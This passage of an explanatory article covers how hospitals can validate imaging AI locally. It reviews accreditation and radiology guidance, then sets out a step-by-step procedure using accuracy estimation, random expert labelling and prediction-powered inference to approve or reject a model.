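In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) issued *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*. It advises hospitals to ask vendors how they tested a tool, how they evaluated its biases, and whether they will tune or validate it on a sample representative of the site where it will be used. It also advises hospitals to keep monitoring the tool after deployment, and to check tools that inform clinical decisions more often than administrative ones. *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026), a viewpoint in the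 medical journal JAMA, also lists testing on local data among the steps for managing risk and bias.

In May 2026 the American College of Radiology approved a practice parameter for imaging AI, written with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine. Under it, imaging facilities should run local acceptance tests before deployment, monitor performance for drift, and define stop rules (American College of Radiology, *First Practice Parameter for Imaging AI*, 2026).

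Neither the Joint Commission's advice on monitoring nor the College's announcement gives a number of cases or a minimum accuracy, so a hospital could follow both with 30 scans or 3,000. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* describes a new certification programme that recognises hospitals for their governance, safeguards and monitoring, but certification doesn't show that a particular model works at a hospital.

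The College also runs Assess-AI, a registry that compares a model's outputs with labels that a language model extracts from radiologists' reports. These labels take little work to collect, but they contain mistakes. If the radiologist saw the assessed model's output before writing the report, the labels may also repeat that model's errors.

With prediction-powered inference, the hospital could use the report-based labels to supply q for thousands of scans and have experts independently label 100 random scans. If the report-based labels predicted the model's correctness with a correlation of 0.9, the margin in the earlier example would fall from 8.1 points to about 3.5.

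### A procedure for one site

Before looking at any results, the hospital should write down the minimum accuracy it will accept, and a minimum sensitivity for any disease it can't afford to miss. It can then proceed as follows:

1. Estimate. Run the model on several thousand recent cases and calculate AC, DoC and ATC, plus ALine if comparison models are available. A low estimate may be reason enough to stop.
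2. Check the assumptions. Compare the share of cases the model flags with the known disease rate, calculate accuracy under both covariate shift and label shift, and ask whether the scanner, the patients or the definition of a positive case differ from the source. Large disagreements are a reason to plan for more labels.
3. Label a random sample. Draw it from all the cases the model would handle, not from those that are easiest to find, and keep the model's output hidden from the experts. Calculate the sample size from the minimum accuracy, counting patients instead of images. If the hospital samples low-confidence cases more heavily, it has to fix the groups and their weights beforehand.
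4. Correct. Combine the labels with the predictions by prediction-powered inference, and report the margin with the estimate. With uneven sampling, do this within each group and then apply the weights. Measure sensitivity separately.
5. Decide. Approve the model if the whole range is above the minimum, and reject it if the whole range is below. Otherwise, label more cases or keep the model out of use.

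In the worked example, the estimated accuracy is 79%, with a range of about 72% to 86%. A hospital that requires 70% can approve the model, and one that requires 90% can reject it. A hospital that requires 80% needs more labels. It should set the final sample size in advance, because if it keeps labelling until the result looks good, it will approve too many weak models.
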